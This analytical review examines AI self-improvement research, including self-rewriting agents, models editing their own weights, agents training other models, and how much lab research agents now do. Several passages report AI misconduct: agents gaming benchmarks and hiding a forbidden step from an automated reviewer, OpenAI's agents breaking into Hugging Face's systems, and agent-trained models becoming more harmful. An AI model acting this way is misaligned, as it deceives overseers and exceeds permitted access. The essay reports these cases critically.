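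Zhang and colleagues tested only two models and put the terminal tasks in only one order. A long test can also be worthwhile if the improved agent later does thousands of similar tasks, while these agents had at most 89 tasks in which to benefit from it. Still, the result suggests that a self-rewriting agent should have to outperform an agent with a good set of notes before anyone credits its more elaborate machinery.

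### Whether improved agents make better improvements

An agent may become better at programming or research without becoming better at rewriting agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that these abilities improve together. Its final score was higher when improved agents edited themselves than when the starting agent made every edit. A coding agent could plausibly improve at both, because changing its own harness is a programming task much like those in the benchmark. The comparison does not show that the gains grow from one round to the next. Such growth would be hard to see on a fixed benchmark, because the tasks still unsolved tend to be the hardest.

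In the eight-day run of AIDE², Weco's human-built agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, proposed all 99 changes to the research agents, which used Gemini 3 Flash. The improved agents never took over the rewriting, so Srikanth and colleagues ran a separate experiment, which they call the ignition test. They gave the best agent from the first 50 steps the job of rewriting agents and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role, with three runs of 50 steps each.

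The average grade ended at 0.780 with the improved agent as rewriter and 0.782 with the human-built one. It came close to its final level after about 20 steps with the improved agent and about 40 with the human-built one, but the runs varied too much to show that the improved agent made progress faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that a decisive test would be too expensive. It would need many more runs, each of which involves grading dozens of agents on a whole set of tasks.

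The ELITE experiments also do not show whether the later versions were better editors, because none of the seven variants that Ren and colleagues tested gives the editing back to the original agent.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Recursa*, try more directly to improve how a system improves itself. In their system, the same model solves tasks and revises the instructions, skills and memory that it uses to solve them. It also records what it has learned about revising and reads these notes before the next revision. The model's weights and the rest of the harness stay fixed. On legal tasks that the system had not practised, the share of answers that met every requirement rose from 30 to 55 per cent with one model and from 35 to 46 per cent with another. These scores don't show whether the notes on revising help. To test that, someone would have to compare the system's results when it revises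 with and without them.

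## Models that edit weights or train other models

A new harness changes what a model reads and which tools it can use, but not the model itself. Changing the weights alters the model's behavior in every harness without adding text to the prompt, so each answer takes no more compute than before. It is also riskier, because the effects are harder to see. An agent that rewrites an instruction can read the new version and see roughly what it will do, but a weight change that improves a model's arithmetic may also damage its French, and nobody will know until someone tests for it.

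An agent can read program code because programmers wrote it in named pieces, so a function called `load_batch` probably loads a batch. Researchers have traditionally seen weights as "opaque byproducts of optimization", in the words of *Weight Space Representation Learning with Neural Fields* (2025). Training spreads an ability over many weights, and each weight contributes to many abilities. A model also has far too many weights for an agent to read. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) used a model with 27 billion weights that could take in 131,072 tokens at a time. Even at one token per weight, its weights would fill that space more than 200,000 times.

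Models struggle even with much smaller networks. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested whether a model could tell what a network had learned to do by reading its weights, without running the network or any code. The model's approach amounted to "local arithmetic plus priors", meaning it did sums on a few of the weights and guessed the rest from what such networks usually do. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that models also have difficulty writing weights. They could write a strategy for a miniature Atari game as a Python program before they could write it as network weights, which required more than 20,000 numbers.

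### Writing one's own training data

Ordinary training avoids this problem because the training program can adjust a weight without anyone understanding what that weight does. A model can therefore change its weights by choosing what to train on.

In SEAL, a method that Adam Zweiger and colleagues published in 2025, a model writes its own training examples and chooses some of the training settings. Given an article about a new bridge, for example, it might write 20 short statements that follow from it and set the training to three passes through them. A training program then adjusts the model's weights, and the model should be able to answer questions about the bridge without the article.

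Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, note that reinforcement learning first has to teach SEAL's model to write useful examples. The researchers set the tasks and the test of usefulness, and the model writes the examples. The same model then learns from them, so the learner is not weaker than its teacher. But Zhang and Li point out that SEAL discards the changed weights after each episode, so although the model may get better at writing examples, what it learns from one set does not carry over to the next.

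### Editing weights directly

A model can also write new values into the weights without any training program. On 2 November 2026, researchers at MIT published a blog post in which GPT-6 Astra did this to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion weights. Before the edit, the small model often repeated itself until it reached its length limit. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Astra changed 131,072 of the weights (0.016 per cent), which raised the small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

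Astra did not need to understand each of those weights. As a model works, it passes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, from layer to layer, and each layer adds something to it. An editor can average the hidden states from answers that loop, do the same for answers that finish, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, u, that separates the two kinds of answer. If W is the matrix of weights through which a layer writes its output, the editor replaces it with

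W − αuuᵀW

where u has length 1 and α sets how much of the direction to remove. If the layer's output has a component of 2 along u, then α = 0.05 reduces it to 1.9. Everything at right angles to u stays the same.

The size of Astra's gain depended on the fault in the model it edited. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by an automated newsroom, reports that Astra could not improve Gemma 3 270M, a tiny Google model that rarely repeats itself. Astra was also far more capable than the model it edited, and the result was measured with a standard maths test.

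In a preprint of 16 November, Fan and colleagues had a model edit itself instead. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, a pool of 3,000 maths problems and its own graded answers to 256 of them. It could write code to read and change its weights, with all training tools switched off. It could also run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or record its hidden states. If it chose an edit, the researchers' software tested it on 256 problems that the model could not see, and the model then submitted or withdrew the edit.

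Over eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. In sessions 3, 4 and 7, it found nothing worth keeping. The table shows the other five sessions, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

| Session | Edit | Reserved problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias +3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | One direction subtracted five times over in the last layer | +6.6 | +4.0 |
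| 5 | Decay rate raised in one layer | +0.2 | withdrawn |
| 6 | Decay rate lowered in 9 layers | +0.2 | withdrawn |
| 8 | Time-step bias +0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | +6.6 |

The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on 490 problems that the model had never seen, with eight answers to each. The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are very unlikely to be due to chance, though the half-point gain in session 1 could be. The check on reserved problems gave the same result for the nearly useless edit in session 1 as for the best one, perhaps because the check allowed much shorter answers than the final test.

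The edits seem to have helped the model finish its answers rather than reason better. An answer counted as wrong if the model was still thinking when it reached the length limit. This happened in 33.6 per cent of the original model's answers and 26.1 per cent after the edit in session 8. About 86 per cent of the finished answers were right in both cases. Only 5.6 per cent of the original model's answers ended in a loop, so a longer limit might have fixed many of the other unfinished answers without any edit.

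Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Fan and colleagues write that the model in use "only gets better", but this was true only because each submitted edit happened to be better than the one it replaced. The check compared each edit only with the original model. If session 8 had come first, session 1 would have replaced its gain of 6.6 points with one of 0.5. Three different results would appear in rising order by chance one time in six.

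Smaller versions of the model failed. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and nine tenths of its code did not run. The 4-billion version tried edits that left it unable to solve anything, then withdrew them. The 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with size, but they analysed only one session of self-editing for each smaller model. At the same answer length, the 27-billion version also withdrew its edit. It succeeded only in sessions with shorter answers, which let it run more tests.

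A second task offers a fairer comparison, though again with only one session per size. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise in a copy of each model, after which the copies could not solve any problems. Only the 27-billion version found the fault. It divided the largest weight by the median weight in each matrix it checked, and got 1,397 for the damaged matrix and at most 162 for the others. It then capped the extreme values in that matrix and in 19 undamaged ones, which raised its copy's score to 33 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the original. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised the score to 55 per cent. Ordinary weaknesses are rarely this easy to find with simple arithmetic.

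Zhang and Li had Qwen3.8-27B edit its own weights over five rounds. In each round, the model wrote eight candidate edits, and a program scored them on 500 hidden maths problems. If the best edit beat the current version, the program merged it into the model, which then wrote the next round's candidates. The score on the hidden problems rose by 1.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 points in the first four rounds and did not rise in the fifth.

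The gain of 0.1 points amounts to two more correct answers out of 2,000. As with AIDE², keeping the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates the progress. On a separate set of 500 problems, accuracy rose from 76.30 to 77.75 per cent. Zhang and Li give no margin of error, but in a similar test by Fan and colleagues, with twice as many answers per problem, it was about 1.5 points either way, so the whole gain may be chance. Zhang and Li also say the editor improves with the model, but they report no comparison with the original editor like the ignition test for AIDE².

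In both studies, people chose mathematics as the target, and a program checked the answers against a key. Neither study reports whether the self-edits damaged other abilities. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of editing, finds that models can write a small working controller from scratch but cannot yet repair or compress large language models without serious side effects. The Rio Times had found no independent replication of Fan and colleagues' result by 26 November.

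It is also unclear how much the editor's reasoning contributes. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that a successful edit may come from search instead of understanding. The edit in session 8 would fit this explanation. It added the same number to every layer of one kind, so a simple program that tried different values might have found it. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) asks whether such edits need a language model.

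### Running a whole training project

An agent can instead do the work of a company's training team, which collects data, writes and runs the training code, and chooses the version to release. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave this job to ten frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3. Each agent trained a copy of the same NVIDIA base model, which has about 30 billion weights, uses 3 billion of them for each token, and had never learned to end an answer. Each agent had up to six days, 1,000 hours of graphics-chip time and $300 for calls to its own model.

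Huang and colleagues told the agents to train the strongest model they could, without naming a benchmark. They then tested the results on 20 benchmarks and had people compare answers without knowing which model had written them. For the benchmarks, they measured how far each agent had closed the gap between the base model and the assistant that NVIDIA had made from it:

100 × (agent's model − base model) / (NVIDIA's assistant − base model)

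If the base model scores 20, NVIDIA's assistant 60 and an agent's model 50, the agent has closed 75 per cent of the gap between the base model and the assistant. Astra's model did best, closing a median of 76 per cent of the gap over the 12 benchmarks where NVIDIA's assistant beat the base model by more than 10 points. NVIDIA's assistant ran with its long reasoning switched off, so its lead may be larger with reasoning on.

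All ten agents produced a working assistant. Voters rated NVIDIA's at 1,182 and Astra's at 1,161, so NVIDIA's would win about 53 per cent of the votes between the two. Voters tended to prefer longer answers, which won 72 per cent of the decisive votes. After a statistical correction for length and formatting, the two assistants were level.

The agents built on a lot of human work. NVIDIA had already trained the base model, and every agent used public collections of instructions and answers. The trained models were also almost certainly much weaker than the frontier models that trained them. The experiment therefore shows that agents can nearly match a known product, but not that they can build their own successors.

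The agents also left out safety, which their instruction did not mention. Three of the ten trained models gave more harmful help than the base model on StrongREJECT, a test of responses to dangerous requests.

### What human feedback added

In a second stage, which began on 10 October, each agent received the votes on its own model, along with the questions and answers behind them, and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA's assistant in the ratings corrected for style. The median gain across all ten was 28 points, enough to turn an even contest into one that the model wins about 54 per cent of the time.

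The largest improvement came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had trained a model whose median answer was only 61 tokens long. After the agent saw the votes, the median rose to 508 tokens, and the model's gap to NVIDIA's assistant shrank from 207 points to 35. The benchmarks would have revealed little of this, since changes in benchmark scores had no clear relation to changes in the human ratings.

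The design gives only weak evidence that the votes caused the improvement. All ten agents received both the votes and three extra days of training, and the extra training alone might have helped. A fair test would give some agents the extra training without the votes.

The ratings are uncertain too. If each model had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more of the ten would have risen about 5 per cent of the time. That figure understates the chance, because the ten results are not independent. Huang and colleagues measured every model against NVIDIA's assistant, so if the assistant's rating was too high in the first stage or too low in the second, all ten models would seem to have improved. The assistant joined the first round of voting on the third of four days, and that round's ratings used only 795 votes.

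Votes are also an incomplete target. In the second stage, the model that MiniMax M3.1 Flash trained went from 2.6 to 24.5 on StrongREJECT, a test on which higher scores mean more help with harmful requests. Huang and colleagues had to run this test separately to find the increase.

### Learning which changes to try

Using more computing time did not reliably help the agents in RSI Arena. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after using 19 of its 1,000 chip-hours in the first stage, yet voters preferred its model to two others that had each taken about 1,000 chip-hours. An agent that chooses its experiments well could save a lot of computing. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to train this skill with a method called LM2LM.

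A model called the proposer reads about a training task and some earlier experiments, then suggests a change to the training recipe. The obvious reward is how much the change improves training when someone tries it. But training the proposer this way on a modest schedule of 100 updates, with 32 situations per update and 8 proposals per situation, would need 25,600 trials. At 45 chip-hours each, the trials would take 1,152,000 chip-hours and cost more than $16 million.

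LM2LM therefore uses a second language model to predict the gain. This predictor reads the records of real experiments, and its predictions become the proposer's reward. The proposer learns to make proposals that the predictor overrates. To limit this, LM2LM periodically runs some of the proposals with the highest predicted gains and adds the measured results to the predictor's records. When Lin and colleagues left the records unchanged, the predictor eventually ranked proposals worse than chance.

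They tested proposals with real training runs on tasks kept out of the proposer's training. The table shows the results for models that write text one token at a time. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte and measure how much better the trained model predicts text.

| Proposer | Average gain | Proposals that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.9 | 70% |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.5 | 53% |
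| GPT-6-sol with 300 experiment records | 6.2 | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after LM2LM | 17.1 | 39% |

The trained proposer had by far the highest average gain, but it won only 52 per cent of direct comparisons with GPT-6-sol when GPT-6-sol could read the records. Its advantage must therefore come mostly from how much it wins or loses by. Almost two in five of its suggestions did harm, so a user would have to test each one before adopting it.

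Lin and colleagues set the target of better text prediction, which was measured in real training runs. The proposer has 27 billion weights, while the 45-hour run in their cost estimate trains a model with 486 million. The proposer did not work on its own training, which followed a procedure people had designed.

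## How much of AI research machines now carry out, and what people still decide

RSI Arena and LM2LM each gave models one job inside an experiment that outside researchers had set up. Only the companies that build frontier models can observe how much of their daily research is now done by agents, so most of the evidence comes from them and deserves some caution.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company's employees get more open-ended tasks as they gain experience. A new engineer gets a task someone else has specified, such as fixing an export button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, and designs the approach herself. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Agents have advanced in the same order, but the evidence for their progress is weaker at each higher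 level.

### Carrying out a specified task

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. The 80 per cent figure has a similar weakness. If an engineer describes a function in two sentences and Claude writes 200 lines, all 200 count as Claude's, even though the engineer decided what the function should do.

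Anthropic repeats one test with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

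Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how much waste the starting code contains, so we shouldn't expect a real training run to become 52 times as fast. The models can be compared fairly with each other because they all start from the same code and the results are timed. Comparing them with people is less reliable, since a person given a week might speed up the code by well over 4 times.

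In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a report of 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimates how often agents finish, without help, the tasks its researchers give them in ordinary work. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from a Russian account of the report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

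| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The high figure for monitoring fits how Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president of research and training, described the training of GPT-6 Astra. He said engineers used to be on call around the clock during a training run in case hardware failed or a job stopped. Towards the end of Astra's training, much of the process ran for long periods with almost no human intervention, as Ynetnews reports in *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra, says it may have reached human-level AI*.

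OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose agents always complete 79 per cent of monitoring tasks and 25 per cent of tasks that involve code for running models. If monitoring makes up a tenth of the delegated tasks and the code tasks make up the rest, agents complete about 30 per cent overall. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the share of monitoring to four tenths, the overall figure rises to about 47 per cent, although the agents are no better at either kind of task.

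Harder tasks could also bias the results the other way, by hiding some of the agents' improvement. OpenAI's earlier report of 6 September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, found that researchers were handing over longer and more demanding tasks as the year went on. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this bias, because two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI could remove more of it by giving its March and October models the same set of tasks, as Anthropic does in its speed test.

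OpenAI's researchers value coding agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median was 30 per cent of the team's computing power. Both questions were hypothetical.

### Designing an approach when a program keeps the score

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In experiments of this kind, the strong model learns from the weak model's answers, including the wrong ones. As in RSI Arena, a method is scored by the percentage of a gap it closes, here the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct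 answers.

If the weak model alone gets 60 per cent of answers right, and the strong model gets 80 per cent after training on correct answers, the gap is 20 points. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week, which in this example would raise the strong model's score to 64.6 per cent. The agents recovered 97 per cent, which would raise it to 79.4 per cent. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

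The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, and their computing cost about $18,000. Two people working forty-hour weeks would have worked about 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as long. Their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

Anthropic calls this an open-ended research project. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists it among tasks that a program can verify. The two descriptions are compatible because the agents were free to choose any method but never had to decide what a good result would be.

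*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a larger study, used the same arrangement on ten language model faults, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief or revealing personal information. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic. Each agent read the literature and the results so far, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then used three to five benchmarks to measure how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed.

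The program combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 64 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 1 per cent on a third, the ordinary average is 43 per cent, but the geometric mean is 16 per cent. An agent therefore could not get a high score by fixing the fault in one test and neglecting the others.

The agents reduced all ten faults. Their top-ranked methods also beat the untrained model on ten benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. In an early trial on a model much closer to a commercial product, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version came close to the released model's scores on the ten faults, the only ones the trial measured.

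For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They supplied 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison favored the agents, as the study acknowledges. The researchers could not see how their ideas performed and revise them, while the agents' top method was the best of about 150 that were scored. If all the methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 3 points, the best of 150 would still score about 8 points above average, and the best of four human ideas about 3 points above.

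Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tested whether human direction helps by comparing 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas did not improve the results. Both groups of agents had read the same survey of published research, so both had human ideas to work from. The result suggests only that an experienced person was no better than the agents at choosing where to start on a task where a score would soon show whether the choice was good.

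People still had to choose the benchmarks and guard against cheating on them. The researchers detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts and excluded those results. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and others hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. The reviewer, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, may have missed some cases.

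### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a question and let them decide what would count as an answer. They obtained two papers from researchers who had submitted them to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent could not look up the answers. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on its own model, graphics chips and access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. Those researchers, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the result.

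The agents did all the engineering without human help. The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, both clear rejections. One paper's highest mark was 3 out of 4 for originality, so lack of originality was not the main problem. The agents also proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, concluded that the ideas were wrong, and presented this weak evidence as a finding.

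Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They sent drafts to AI reviewers for dozens of rounds. No review recommended acceptance, and the reviewers made many of the objections that the human authors later raised. The agents usually responded by adding a caveat to the text when they should have designed a better experiment. A model can evidently find faults in a research project, as in arithmetic, without being able to correct them.

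Two papers are a small sample. Their authors knew that an agent had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days, so it is hard to tell how harsh the test was. Lack of time or money does not explain the failures, because both agents stopped with hours left and less than half of the $3,000 spent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, nearly all the same failures appeared. Stronger models have come out since, and the researchers plan to test some of them.

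Claude Opus 4.8 did well in the study of model faults and badly on the NeurIPS questions. The studies differ in many ways, but the most important difference seems to be that only the first gave agents a score. An agent with a poor idea for reducing flattery got a low score soon after half an hour of training and could try something else. On a NeurIPS question, an agent had to recognise for itself that its experiment was poor and that it had wasted a day.

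Anthropic tested a smaller piece of this ability on its own researchers' work. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open question, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took an unhelpful direction before later correcting course. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them to suggest a next step. Another Claude, with access to how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

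There were 129 such moments. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons, or about 66. Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent, or about 83, in April 2026. With so few cases, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The 64 per cent does not mean that Claude usually chooses better than a researcher, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If w is the share of moments at which researchers choose badly, these two figures imply that the judge would prefer Claude in

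64w + 20(1 − w)

per cent of all moments. That exceeds 50 only if w is above 0.68, which would mean that Anthropic's researchers go wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions.

Nobody carried out Claude's suggestions, either. The judge knew that the researcher's choice had led nowhere and compared it with an untested plan. A second researcher who answered the same 129 questions without knowing the outcome might also have beaten the first one much of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is therefore better evidence than either percentage.

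### Where Claude judged Claude

Claude also judged which work sessions counted as successful in Anthropic's figures. A session counted if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up from 26 per cent six months earlier. In one such task, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the single setting responsible in about two hours, a job that would normally have taken a person two or three days. Nobody had to rely on a judge to know that the fix worked, because Claude could reproduce the crash and confirm that the fix stopped it, but many open-ended tasks have no such test.

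Kaddour and colleagues found that models tend to be too generous when judging software. Even so, a generous judge can understate progress. If it approved every successful session and a fifth of the failures, the measured success rates of 26 and 76 per cent would correspond to true rates of about 8 and 70 per cent, an improvement of about 62 percentage points rather than 50.

A judge whose errors change over time is a greater problem. As models improve, their failures may become harder to spot. If the judge caught every failure at first but missed half of them six months later, the true success rate would have risen only from 26 to 52 per cent. Anthropic could test for this by having engineers grade a random sample of sessions from each period. OpenAI's September report has a similar weakness, because an agent also classified its outcomes and the company left out the uncertain ones.

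Claude also supplied some of the ratings for Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". The figure was 26 per cent in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). For example, Claude may diagnose a broken data pipeline, repair it and test it, then ask an engineer whether to deploy the fix. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran entirely without people, according to Infobae (2026).

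The index weights each task by human working time, so a task that accounts for twenty hours counts ten times as much as one that accounts for two. It is therefore more informative than a count of tasks or lines of code, but hours do not measure how much depends on a decision. A research director may need only an afternoon to choose between two projects that will each occupy a team for months. Measured in hours, Claude could lead far more than 26 per cent of the work while people still made every such choice.

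The index also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46 per cent, which is a success rate for delegated tasks. If researchers delegated a tenth of their work and agents completed 46 per cent of that tenth, agents would be doing less than 5 per cent of the total.

Anthropic could score the speed test with a clock, and the agents' methods in the weak-to-strong project against a measurable floor and ceiling, without a model's opinion. It relied on Claude's verdicts for open-ended work and for the choice of next steps. The evidence is therefore least independent for the abilities that would let a system direct its own research.

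### Who chooses the goals

At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company's September report classified coding agents' text by the type of work it served and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is limited evidence that people do the planning, because planning would take up little of the text even if agents did all of it. A decision to abandon a project fits in one sentence, while the code for the next project may run to thousands of lines.

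For the November report, OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. Infobae gives the fullest account of their answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who work on pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) credited people with every central idea they named. Models had helped implement the ideas.

Pretraining researchers on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had identified key insights during their joint work. Another had come up with the main idea himself but said it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

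These are recollections about a sample of ideas, and it is hard to say who deserves credit for an idea that came out of a long conversation. A researcher may forget that Codex made a suggestion, or may credit Codex with an idea after guiding it most of the way there. The change between two models a couple of months apart is still notable, because pretraining ideas help determine how capable the next model will be. If the accounts are right, Codex has begun to contribute to the design of its successors as well as to their code.

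Scientists outside AI companies divide the work in a similar way. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a paper by three OpenAI employees, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring possible directions often asked it to propose what to investigate. When they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or assess it. The messages don't show whether the scientists took the advice.

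### The dispute over research judgement

Anthropic describes research taste and judgement as the ability to tell which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end, and calls this a human advantage "for now". Researchers disagree about how long that advantage will last, even those who work with the same agents every day. Several of OpenAI's researchers complained that agents lack taste and produce sloppy work that needs close review. One said he had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

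The best reason to expect people to keep their advantage in choosing research problems is that it is hard to train models to make these choices well. Models have improved most where a program can score many attempts quickly. Nobody can score a choice of problem that way, because years may pass before anyone knows whether it was a good one, and by then many other things have affected the result. Anthropic considers it possible that more computing power and data cannot give models the judgement of a great researcher, and that this would require a new kind of model.

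The company replies that great judgement may matter less than people think. Ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Between them, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are already good at this. This is a strong argument that agents can do most of the work, but it does not show that models will learn to have the rare ideas. Their rarity makes this harder, because models have few examples to learn from.

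Anthropic also suggests that taste may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. The comparison is not very convincing, because most people can tell at once whether a joke has been explained correctly, so a developer can collect thousands of reliable ratings in a day. LM2LM is better evidence, because its trained proposer brought larger average gains than the much more capable GPT-6-sol. Choosing promising experiments is part of research judgement, and models could be trained to do it because real training runs measured the gains.

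Research judgement is probably several abilities that models will acquire at different times. A researcher may learn within hours whether she picked the right experiment, but it may take weeks to learn whether she was right to abandon an approach, and years to learn whether she chose the right field. Models have made measurable progress on decisions with quick feedback, but Kirgis and colleagues found that mid-2026 models were poor at those with slower feedback. No study has yet tested whether a model can choose a research programme better than an experienced scientist, and such a test might take so long that newer models would replace the ones being tested.

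People's judgement may be a poor standard for the slowest decisions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research by agents could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither the agents nor the people checking it would notice. The risk is greatest for tasks with no clear measure of success, and it exists even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. If people cannot reliably recognise good work on such tasks, they cannot train a model to recognise it either, and they would keep making these decisions only because there is no better option.

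Some of the decisions people still make also depend only partly on skill. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. A model might predict more accurately than any manager how much a pause would delay the next release and how much it would reduce risk. Someone would still have to decide whether the reduction in risk justified the delay, and answer to the public for that decision.

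## How reliance on machines affects the people who must judge their work

People who decide whether to trust a proof, merge a program or release a model now judge a lot of work that they did not do themselves. Reliance on machines could slowly weaken these checks. As machines produce more, people check a smaller share of the output. People also get less practice because they do less of the work, so the checks they still make may get worse. Licklider wanted computers to do the calculating and plotting and leave the judging to people, but people may learn to judge partly by doing that work. There is good evidence that output in software has outgrown human checking, but the evidence on whether people's skills suffer is mixed.

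### More code than people can review

Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, bundles of edits that a colleague can review before they are added to the shared program. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests per month within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. More people were also writing code by then, so the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high, while the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high.

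| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If the starting shares hold for early 2025, people then commented on 39 of every 100 pull requests and left 11 unreviewed. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and people commented on about 65 of them and left about 99 unreviewed. They were checking more changes than before, but nine times as many went in unreviewed. People approved the rest without a comment. Some may have read the code carefully first, but the company's records cannot show this.

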